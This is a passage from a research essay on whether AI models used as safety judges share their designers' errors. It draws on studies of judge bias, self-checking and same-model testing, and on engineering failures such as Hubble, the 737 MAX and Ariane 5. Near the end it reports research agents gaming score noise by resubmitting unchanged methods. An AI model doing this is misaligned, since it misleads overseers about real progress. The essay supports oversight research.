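Researchers in those experiments compared the programs' outputs, but the programs never examined one another. A safety judge has a better chance of catching an error because it can read the design and reason about where it might go wrong. Language models already do similar work when they grade answers, choose between solutions and write tests for code. Researchers have measured their accuracy on exam questions and programming problems, which have agreed answers. Nobody has comparable answers for the safety of agent designs, so these experiments can show how models share errors, but not how often a judge would approve a dangerous agent.

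### Measuring overlap in mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. Any measure of shared error has to subtract this expected agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an existing measure that did so but treated any two wrong answers as agreement. Their version, called CAPA, counts two models as agreeing only if they choose the same option:

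κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 4 percent. When both are wrong, they pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which happens on 1.3 percent of all the questions. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3 percent. If the models actually agree on 75 percent of the questions, κ is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A κ of zero means that they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

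CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ, but CAPA treats the two models as almost identical.

### Judges favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions in 14 fields. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

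All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since a good judge resembles other good models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounted for 12 to 42 percent of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B).

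These scores combine correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepted, so they don't directly measure false approvals. A judge might also recognise a correct answer more easily when it resembles the judge's own. Goel and colleagues add that they have shown only a correlation. To show causation, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

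### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. They used published results from two leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
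| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But errors shared for that reason make a judge just as unreliable as errors shared for any other.

Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts the designer's answer if it matches its own. If the judge is also wrong on half of the problems the designer gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, the judge accepts 30 percent of the designer's errors. If the judge were right 80 percent of the time and its errors were independent of the designer's, it would accept only about 7 percent (0.2 × 1/3, where 1/3 is the chance that two wrong answers match).

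Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. On Helm, each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A real judge can also examine the reasoning behind an answer, so this simulation probably exaggerates how much two models' errors would overlap in a careful review.

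On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different developers, other things being equal. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, which has no comparable data on architecture, a shared developer added only 2.2 points.

Accuracy mattered too, and on Helm it mattered much more than the developer. The regression that Kim and colleagues published gives these predictions for two models from different developers, where "strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy:

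| Pair | Same wrong answer, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer, Helm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two weak models | 39% | 52% |
| One weak, one strong | 38% | 58% |
| Two strong models | 45% | 74% |

In a separate test of judgements rather than exam answers, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairings by hand. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to screen applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent (0.75^20) if the employers' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the overlap may not all have been error. Even so, 20 rejections by separately chosen models were far weaker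 evidence than 20 independent rejections would have been.

### Whether stronger models share more errors

Goel and colleagues also found more overlap among more capable models. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. κ was higher in the more accurate groups, both on MMLU-Pro and on a set of reasoning problems. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so question difficulty didn't explain much of the trend.

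The 2026 study of 224 programming problems appears to contradict this, because Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct. They compared the number of tests that two solutions both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. On ten tests, the resulting score averages 0 if the failures are independent and is 3 if both solutions fail exactly the same tests. GPT-OSS, which had the highest share of fully correct solutions, averaged 0.80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, averaged 2.40 with each other.

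Part of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers compared. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models. Nogueira and colleagues compared each model with the other 11, most of which were weaker than GPT-OSS. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, got 45 percent of its retained solutions fully right, while GPT-OSS got 80 percent. Kim and colleagues' regression also predicts less overlap between a strong and a weak model than between two strong ones. The choice of models doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because two weak models overlap least in the Helm results, while a weak pair overlaps most in the code study.

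The measures also differ. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models' wrong answers match on the questions both get wrong, regardless of how many such questions there are. Nogueira and colleagues' score counts failures on the same test, even if the programs give different wrong outputs. These measures can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, two weak models each get 50 wrong, 30 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer on 12. Two strong models each get 10 wrong, 5 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer on 4. The number of matching errors is lower for the strong models, 4 instead of 12, but their share of the questions both models got wrong is higher, 80 percent instead of 40.

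When the judge looks for a matching answer, the strong judge would accept 4 of its partner's 10 errors (40 percent), and the weak judge would accept 12 of its partner's 50 (24 percent). The strong pair is safer overall because it makes fewer errors, but its judge misses a larger share of them. Littlewood described the same pattern in hardware, where the shared fraction of failures can rise as components improve.

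The tasks may explain some of what remains. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and its writer may have deliberately made one of them tempting. A strong model can rule out the implausible options and still choose the tempting one. A program can be wrong in many more ways, and weaker models may share basic mistakes that stronger ones avoid. Errors in an answer key would also make strong models look more alike, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing a mistake.

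A company with a capable designer would probably choose an equally capable judge, so the comparison between strong models is more relevant, and the 2025 papers have far more data on it. But designing an agent is more like writing a program than choosing from a list, so the amount of overlap in multiple-choice tests may not apply to agent design. Knight and Leveson's experiment, when repeated with coding agents, showed that programs written by different developers' models can still fail on exactly the same inputs.

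The code study's results do not ease concerns about using one model twice. Solutions from the same model scored 0.36 higher than solutions from different models on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases. For GPT-OSS, the edge-case difference was 1.47.

### Self-preference or a shared inability to see the error

A model might approve its own mistake because it favours its own work, or because it lacks the knowledge to detect the mistake. Engineers could counter favouritism by hiding who produced a design, but that won't help if the judge can't detect the error.

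In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied whether models favor their own answers, using problems that have definite answers. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because the order can affect a judge's choice.

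Most of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. On mathematics problems where Qwen2.5-72B and another model disagreed and only one was right, Qwen was correct 97 percent of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86 percent of the time. On factual questions, it did so 73 percent of the time. The 97 percent figure alone would make Qwen look like an excellent judge, although it missed most of its own errors when shown a correct alternative.

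Stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to defend the ones they made, particularly in mathematics and factual knowledge. This doesn't prove that they favoured their own work, because a model that gets a question wrong probably also judges other models' answers to it badly.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by reproducing four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues' experiment. They took the questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose the inferior answer just as often when another model had written it, authorship couldn't be the reason.

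On average, this accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. In a reading-comprehension test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5 percent chance of being better, and rated other models' wrong answers 7.6 points higher. Gemma-2-9B still showed some favouritism, rating its own inferior answers to open-ended requests 22.9 points higher than other models' inferior answers.

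The remaining effect also grew with model size in one family, Qwen2.5. On those open-ended requests, the three smallest models showed no preference for their own inferior answers over other models' inferior answers. The preference was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. Other language models judged which answers were better, so this is weaker evidence than a test with definite answers.

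A model therefore misses its own errors somewhat more often than another model's, but most of the problem is that it can't recognise either as wrong. Anonymous review is unlikely to solve this problem. Two models can give the same wrong answer, and a judge that finds the answer convincing will accept it from either. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison would then show no self-preference, even though the judge would share the designer's error.

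### Checking by another model family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured whether it helps to have a different model check an answer. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in another family. The checker saw the problem and the proposed answer, reasoned about them, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

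They measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95 percent of the correct answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones. Then 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.10), or 88 percent, of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 8 points. If the checker accepts only 20 percent of the wrong answers, the gain is 15 points.

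Checking by a model from another family gave the largest gains, and self-checking gave the smallest. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers when they checked their own work or that of models in the same family, but slightly less likely when they checked work from another family. Even among pairs from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. The rate of accepting wrong answers measures false approval more directly than Goel and colleagues' scores, which don't count wrong answers separately.

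The comparison between families probably overstates the advantage somewhat. A strong model checking other families often sees the work of weak models, whose mistakes may be easy to spot and whose accuracy has much room to improve. When it checks its own work, it sees only a strong model's mistakes. However, Lu and colleagues also treated the original and further-trained versions of a model as different families, even though they share most of their training, which would tend to understate the advantage.

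Self-checking also gains little because some models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of answers from Qwen3 and 73 percent from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1 to 2 percent from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Once a model has removed the errors it can recognise, a second check by the same model finds little. The remaining errors are the ones most likely to pass inspection, just as common faults made up a larger share of those left in the reactor programs after acceptance testing.

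### When checking is easier than producing

The strongest reason for optimism is that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a large Sudoku puzzle may take a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. A model that is bad at finding solutions could therefore be good at rejecting wrong ones. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual and scientific questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Even on the puzzles and mathematics, self-checking added little.

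Whether safety review is more like Sudoku or a factual question depends on the hazard. If the battery company knows the limits on the grid's frequency, it can check a simulation against them without knowing how to design a good agent. But someone has to know to include the batteries' effect on the grid in the simulation.

Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were also better at judging answers to them, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. Judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict were less likely to favour their own wrong answers. At least some of these errors were therefore slips that the model could correct without new information.

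### Slips or blind spots

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished models that lack the knowledge to correct an error from models that have it but fail to use it. He showed a model the same error either in a user's message or in text the model had supposedly just written. If the model corrects the user's error but continues from its own, it must have had the knowledge to correct both.

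Tsui tested 14 models that don't normally reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from simple arithmetic to faulty steps in long solutions. On average, the models were 64.5 percent less likely to reach the right answer when an error appeared in their own text than when it was attributed to a user. With a gap of that size, a model that recovered from 80 percent of the errors attributed to a user would recover from about 28 percent of its own. Tsui calls this gap a "self-correction blind spot", but the errors are slips that the models already knew enough to correct.

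Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3 percent. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included mistakes and corrections reduced it by 76 percent, even though few of the examples involved mathematics. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning steps, had little or no gap. Tsui traced the problem to training data that rarely shows people or models making a mistake and then correcting it.

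This result is less encouraging than it looks, because Tsui had inserted the errors. The tested model might never have made many of them itself, so it is not surprising that it could fix them. He also collected errors that models had made on their own and failed to correct. When he presented these as someone else's work, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

At least 4 to 11 percent of the natural errors were slips. The rest could be blind spots, or slips that would need more reasoning to expose, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Changing the apparent author exposed only a few of the errors, which agrees with Roytburg and colleagues' finding that authorship explains only a small part of the problem.

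A Scientist AI would presumably reason at length, so the simple mistakes in Tsui's experiment are unlikely to be its main problem. Blind spots are more worrying, because they are errors the model misses even after long reasoning and even when the work is attributed to a different source.

### Tests written by the same model

Software developers now often ask a model to write a program and then to write tests for it. This is the closest existing parallel to a predictor that recommends a design and generates the stress tests for it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often such tests find the program's faults.

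The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to solve tasks from three standard sets of programming problems. They kept solutions that ran but gave a wrong output on at least one reference test. They left out solutions that failed more than half the tests, because those faults were too easy to find. They then had models write tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed.

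Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with about 25 percent for tests it wrote in a new conversation where it saw only the task description. All five models did better without seeing the program, by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. Asking a model to reason step by step or to question its own tests didn't make up for having seen the code. Even deliberately vague task descriptions generally led to better tests than a full description with the faulty program.

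The difference came from the outputs the tests expected, not from how much of the program they ran. In nearly every condition, the tests ran more than 90 percent of the program's lines. Tests written with the code in view often used inputs on which the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs, but they expected the wrong output. If a program should return 5 but returns 13, a test that expects 13 will pass it.

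Other experiments found the same problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model treated a program's faulty behaviour as intended and wrote a test that required it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests from faulty code, and only about 3 percent of those tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. This figure isn't comparable with the one from Konstantinou and colleagues, because it is a share of individual tests, while they counted faults that any test in a set detected.

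Hiding the faulty program removes one source of shared error, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. The model may have misread the task in the same way twice, which would be a shared error, or it may be bad at writing tests. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't compare tests by the same model with tests by a different one, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Writing the expected output is difficult in any case. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that AI-written tests detected at most about 30 percent of faults, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the correct behaviour.

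These results suggest that the battery company's stress tests could miss the problem even if someone outside the company added the missing scenario. An outside engineer might ask for a test in which all 50,000 batteries switch at once. If the predictor also supplied the expected effect on the grid, it would predict almost none, and a simulation built from its theories would show the same result.

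## Cases from engineering and from AI laboratories

Engineers have made the battery company's mistake with much simpler equipment. When Perkin-Elmer polished the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope around 1980, it used one optical instrument both to decide where to remove glass and to certify the finished shape. The instrument was faulty, so the company polished the mirror to the wrong shape and then approved it.

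### Hubble's mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope on 24 April 1990 and announced about two months later that it had a major optical flaw. A board of investigation explained the flaw in NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990). The telescope was meant to focus 70 percent of a star's light within 0.1 arcseconds of the image's centre (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but that much light spread out to 0.7 arcseconds. The mirror was too flat away from its centre, and the error was ten times larger than the specification allowed.

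To shape a telescope mirror, opticians reflect light off its surface, compare the result with what the right shape would produce, polish the areas that differ, and test again. A curve like Hubble's is hard to test directly, so they use a null corrector, an instrument that bends the test light so that a mirror of the right shape looks spherical. They polish until the mirror passes this test, so the null corrector determines the mirror's final shape.

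Perkin-Elmer's null corrector consisted of two small mirrors and a lens. The spacing between them had to be right to within 10 micrometres, but the lens was about 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times the tolerance. The assembly records are missing, but the board thought the most likely explanation was a mistaken measurement. A technician setting the lens's position tried to bounce light off the end of a metal rod, but it reflected off a cap on the rod instead, where some non-reflective coating had broken away. The adjusting screws couldn't move the lens as far as this false measurement required, so the staff added spacers.

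The error was a slip by the company's own theory of optics, because anyone who compared the instrument with its design would have recognised it. But for the people polishing the mirror, it worked like a blind spot. Each round of polishing brought the mirror closer to the faulty template, and the finished surface matched it to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, better than the contract required. Further polishing and testing with the same instrument could only have confirmed the result.

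Perkin-Elmer had planned to rely on one instrument, and NASA had accepted the plan. The company believed no other device could measure the mirror to a hundredth of a wavelength. It intended to establish the instrument's accuracy by carefully measuring its parts and the gaps between them, but the NASA board found no record that anyone had certified the instrument. Nobody remeasured the gaps after assembly. The designers had left openings for that purpose, but the rod for the crucial measurement was too long to fit inside the assembled instrument.

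### The readings that disagreed

In *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, Rodney traced the mirror's error to the assembly of one of the project's three null correctors. Readings from the other two revealed the error.

The staff aligned their equipment using an inverse null corrector, which imitated the light from a perfect mirror. The main instrument should therefore have shown no distortion, but it showed the same distortion every time they set up the test. They also measured the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror using a null corrector made only of lenses, and it too showed that the mirror had the wrong shape.

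The staff blamed the two extra instruments. They called the main one "certified" and the others "uncertified", although nobody had defined the terms. The board did find a small design error in the inverse null corrector, but even with that error it was about three times more accurate than it needed to be to detect the distortion it showed. The lens-only instrument was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength, and the mirror's error was 0.4 of a wavelength.

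Hubble differs from the battery example, in which nobody had a second source of information. Perkin-Elmer had two such sources but disregarded them because they were less precise than the instrument they contradicted. A company with a very capable predictor could easily disregard a cruder safety check for the same reason. But the check only has to be accurate enough to detect the error in question, and an error that matters for safety may be large.

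The board also described why the division that made the mirror settled the disagreement internally, even though some of the staff were deeply concerned that the readings might indicate a real flaw. The company's quality inspectors weren't experts in optics, reported to the project's manager, and couldn't enter the locked area where the staff had assembled the instrument. The project was also late, far over budget and under threat of cancellation. When an advisory group suggested simple tests for a gross error, the managers didn't seriously consider them.

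NASA had already paid for work that could have served as a more independent check. It had directed Perkin-Elmer to order a backup mirror from the Eastman Kodak Company. Kodak tested its mirror with two null correctors, one based on lenses and one on mirrors, both different in design from Perkin-Elmer's. The mirror passed both tests, and the board had "every reason to believe" that its shape was right. NASA chose the Perkin-Elmer mirror for the flight, but nobody had used Kodak's mirror or instruments to look for a gross error in the Perkin-Elmer mirror.

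Nobody planned a full test of the assembled telescope because it would have cost about as much as the whole optical assembly. The board pointed out that a much less demanding test could have exposed the flaw, but the project's staff had believed that only a test as accurate as the mirrors would be meaningful.

### Assumptions about pilots

The same organisation polished and measured Hubble's mirror. Even when a separate authority must approve a design, it can miss an error if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the designers.

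One Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner crashed in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. Everyone on board both aircraft died. Both crews faced unintended activation of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), automatic flight-control software that can push the aircraft's nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had assessed the danger of such a malfunction.

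Such an assessment depends partly on what the assessors expect pilots to do. They will rate a malfunction as less dangerous if they assume that the crew will quickly recognise and correct it. According to the NTSB, Boeing based its assumptions about pilots' recognition and response on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The crews in the two accidents, who faced several alarms and alerts at the same time, didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

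According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the assumptions "were used in the design of the airplane" and described a gap between the assumptions used to certify it and what the crews experienced. The NTSB also told the FAA that the assumptions in the FAA's own guidance were inadequate. A regulator that checked Boeing's analysis against this guidance would have found that the two matched.

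This case is a closer match to a blind spot than Hubble is. The designer and the judge were separate organisations, but they shared the same assumptions about how pilots behave, and those assumptions omitted something important. The evidence that the assumptions affected the safety judgement is stronger than the evidence that they affected the design. The NTSB's findings concern hazard assessments that Boeing carried out as part of the design process, and only Sumwalt said directly that the assumptions shaped the design. The NTSB's report shows that the assumptions were wrong but does not apportion blame for the crashes, because the NTSB left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the authorities leading the accident investigations.

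Boeing's assumptions appeared in documents that outsiders could read, so an investigator could test them, for instance by setting off several alarms at once while crews flew a simulator. But if a hazard is missing from all of a predictor's theories, there is no written assumption about it for anyone to question.

### Two copies of the same software

On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the inquiry's findings. Both of the rocket's inertial reference systems, which tell the flight computer how the rocket is moving and which way it points, had failed at the same time.

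The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) found that the rocket had two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the flight computer would switch to the other if the active one failed. This arrangement protects against a broken part in one unit, but it offered no protection here because, as ESA reports, the failure came from errors in the specification and design of the software, which both units shared. For a fault of this kind, the beta factor is 1.

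Ariane is an example of redundancy without diversity rather than of one source both designing and judging, because neither unit designed or assessed the other. It corresponds to a company that adds a second copy of its predictor as a backup. The case is still somewhat relevant to judging, because people had reviewed and tested the rocket extensively before the flight. ESA reports that this work didn't include adequate analysis and testing of the inertial reference system or of the complete flight control system. The unit was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4, an earlier rocket, but its good record there didn't show that it would work on Ariane 5. A predictor's good record with single batteries would be similarly weak evidence about 50,000 of them.

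### What accident reports leave out

These investigations can't show how often the same arrangement does no harm. Boards of inquiry examine failed projects, so they miss those that used one accurate instrument both to guide the work and to certify it. Perkin-Elmer, for example, had built a successful 1.5-metre demonstration mirror with an earlier version of the null corrector that later gave it wrong readings. Three disasters are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10 such projects or 3 in 10,000.

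Investigators also know which warnings turned out to be true, and the NASA board admitted that its judgements benefited from hindsight. The staff had been wrong to dismiss two instruments, but the board had no count of how often engineers are right to dismiss an odd reading from an inferior instrument. Without that count, nobody can say how much weight the two instruments' readings deserved before the launch.

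The reports are better evidence of how a shared error gets past people looking for errors than of how often shared errors occur. In the Hubble case, skilled staff had contrary data and explained them away. To estimate the frequency, researchers need records that also include failures without a shared cause.

### Shared failures in nuclear plants

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that covers both common-cause and independent failures in the country's nuclear industry. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) used it in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* to estimate how often redundant parts such as pumps, valves and generators fail together.

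Their estimates take the form of alpha factors. An alpha factor is the share of failure events in which a given number of components in a group fail together from the same cause. The averages across the industry are:

| Outcome of a failure event | 1991–2005 data | 1997–2015 data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pair: both fail | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Group of three: exactly two fail | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Group of three: all fail | 0.9% | 0.5% |
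| Group of four: all fail | 0.5% | 0.3% |

An alpha factor is a share of failure events, while a beta factor is a share of component failures. In 1,000 failure events among pairs, the newer data imply about 980 events that disable one component and 20 that disable both. That makes 1,020 component failures, 40 of which have a shared cause, so β is about 0.04. The same calculation gives about 0.08 for the older data. Both figures are near or below the low end of the range of 0.07 to 0.4 that Littlewood cited from a 1981 review, and far below the 0.3 in the hypothetical AI example.

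The results for groups of three also show that the beta-factor model is too pessimistic about hardware, because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. About three-quarters of the shared failures in these groups left one component working, so a third pump improves reliability more than the model predicts. A third query to a predictor with a blind spot wouldn't add the same benefit.

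Industry-wide averages hide large differences between components and between causes of failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, found that the alpha factors for strainers, which keep debris out of the water supply, are two to three times the general average, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 percent below it. When motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1.1 percent of events disable both pumps of a pair. The share is 1.5 percent for failures caused by design, manufacture or installation, and 3.5 percent for those caused by the environment.

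Design faults are the nearest equivalent to a predictor's blind spot. Across all components, their alpha factors are 40 to 80 percent above the general average, but most design faults still affect only one component at a time. A software fault is much less likely to be confined in this way because every copy of the software contains it, as the Ariane flight showed.

Littlewood had warned that β might rise as components became more reliable. The opposite seems to have happened in US nuclear plants, where the shared fraction roughly halved between the two periods, so shared failures must have become rarer faster than independent ones. The industry has spent decades recording shared failures and looking for defences against them. Its experience suggests that people can reduce β when they can observe these failures and learn from them.

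### The limits of the nuclear figures

The estimates have become harder to produce as common-cause events have become rarer. The database contains 164 events for 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year, but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, or about 3 a year. Ma and colleagues write that researchers may need a new method because the data are becoming too sparse for meaningful estimates.

A correction by Ma and Kvarfordt shows how much these figures depend on what researchers count. The first edition of their report estimated that when one type of emergency pump failed to start, both pumps in a pair would fail 0.57 percent of the time. But the count of independent failures included plants with only one such pump, where a shared failure was impossible. Only five reactors had two or more. When Ma and Kvarfordt removed the others, no failures remained, independent or shared, and the estimate rose to 2.05 percent,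 the industry average that their method uses when there is no other information.

A company that tried to measure β for an AI judge could make a similar mistake. If it counted every design the judge had reviewed, including those from other designers, the easy rejections would make the errors that the judge shares with its own designer seem rarer than they are. The company would also have far fewer failures to learn from than the nuclear industry, and each one might be a serious accident.

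The figures come mostly from mechanical and electrical equipment, and they can't be carried over to software. In the 2024 fiscal year, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could support similar estimates for digital control systems. Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems in such systems. Redundant copies of a control program can fail together, as on Ariane, or one faulty program can disable several different systems that depend on it. For the second problem, they would trace each dependence explicitly instead of assigning it an average rate. An engineer could do the same for a predictor by listing every design choice, test and verdict that depends on it.

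A backup pump also differs from an inspector in that it takes over another pump's work but never inspects that pump. The nuclear data can therefore show how often two similar parts break for the same reason, but not how often an inspector overlooks a fault it helped create.

### Automated safety researchers at Anthropic

AI laboratories have begun to let language models decide how to make other models safer, which puts a model in the designer role. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that, with minimal human intervention, corrects failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the truth.

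A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), describes in detail who designed the training methods and who judged them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built research agents from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to correct, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour, using a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and submitted the trained model for scoring. It then studied the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

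The work was divided as follows:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Propose the training method and data | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approve the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Score the trained model | Three to five benchmarks for each behaviour |
| Check that general ability had survived | Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following |
| Test whether the improvement carried over | A hidden benchmark and a simulated audit |
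| Confirm suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |

Claude therefore had both roles when it reviewed the code, but the scores were a more independent check. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were trying to improve on but never saw the test questions. They weren't told that the hidden benchmark existed, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. Some benchmarks used fixed rules for grading, and others used a language model. Scores from a language model were independent of the agents only to the extent that the grader's errors differed from theirs.

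The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The figure was lowest for sycophancy, 82 percent for deception, and highest for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

From the leading methods, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the one with the best result on the hidden benchmark for further testing. They recognised that this made the benchmark part of the selection, so they ran another test that had played no part in it. For this they used Petri, an open-source tool that simulates adversarial conversations to draw out bad behaviour, as Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* explains. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and length of conversation. This is good evidence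 that the agents had made real improvements and hadn't merely learned the quirks of their scores.

In another experiment, the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, and the resulting method didn't generalise. Like the experiments with reward models, this finding supports using several different judges. But several benchmarks can share a gap, and the agents would have no reason to correct a behaviour that none of the benchmarks measured.

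### Selection, noise and review by the same model

The study compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. These people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a fair contest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also an example of the optimizer's curse. It is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which they point out biases it upwards.

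Some agents deliberately exploited noise in the scores. Monitoring identified 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result. One such rerun reached the top three for its behaviour. None of the 39 was among the methods that the study reported as its best.

That 2.4 percent is the share that monitoring detected, and Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case. The same model had also approved the code in advance, so its second review probably added little protection against flaws that it doesn't recognise. A score from a hidden benchmark could expose some of these errors even if no one recognises them in the code.

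The five parallel agents weren't independent either. They were copies of one model, read the same survey of earlier research, and could see each other's results. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods used the same general approach, and for power-seeking, 95 percent did. Sharing results seemed to help, since in single trials on sycophancy the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap with sharing and 17.1 percent without it. But agreement among the five would be weak evidence that an approach was safe, because the model, survey and results they shared could also explain it.

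### When the audit becomes the target

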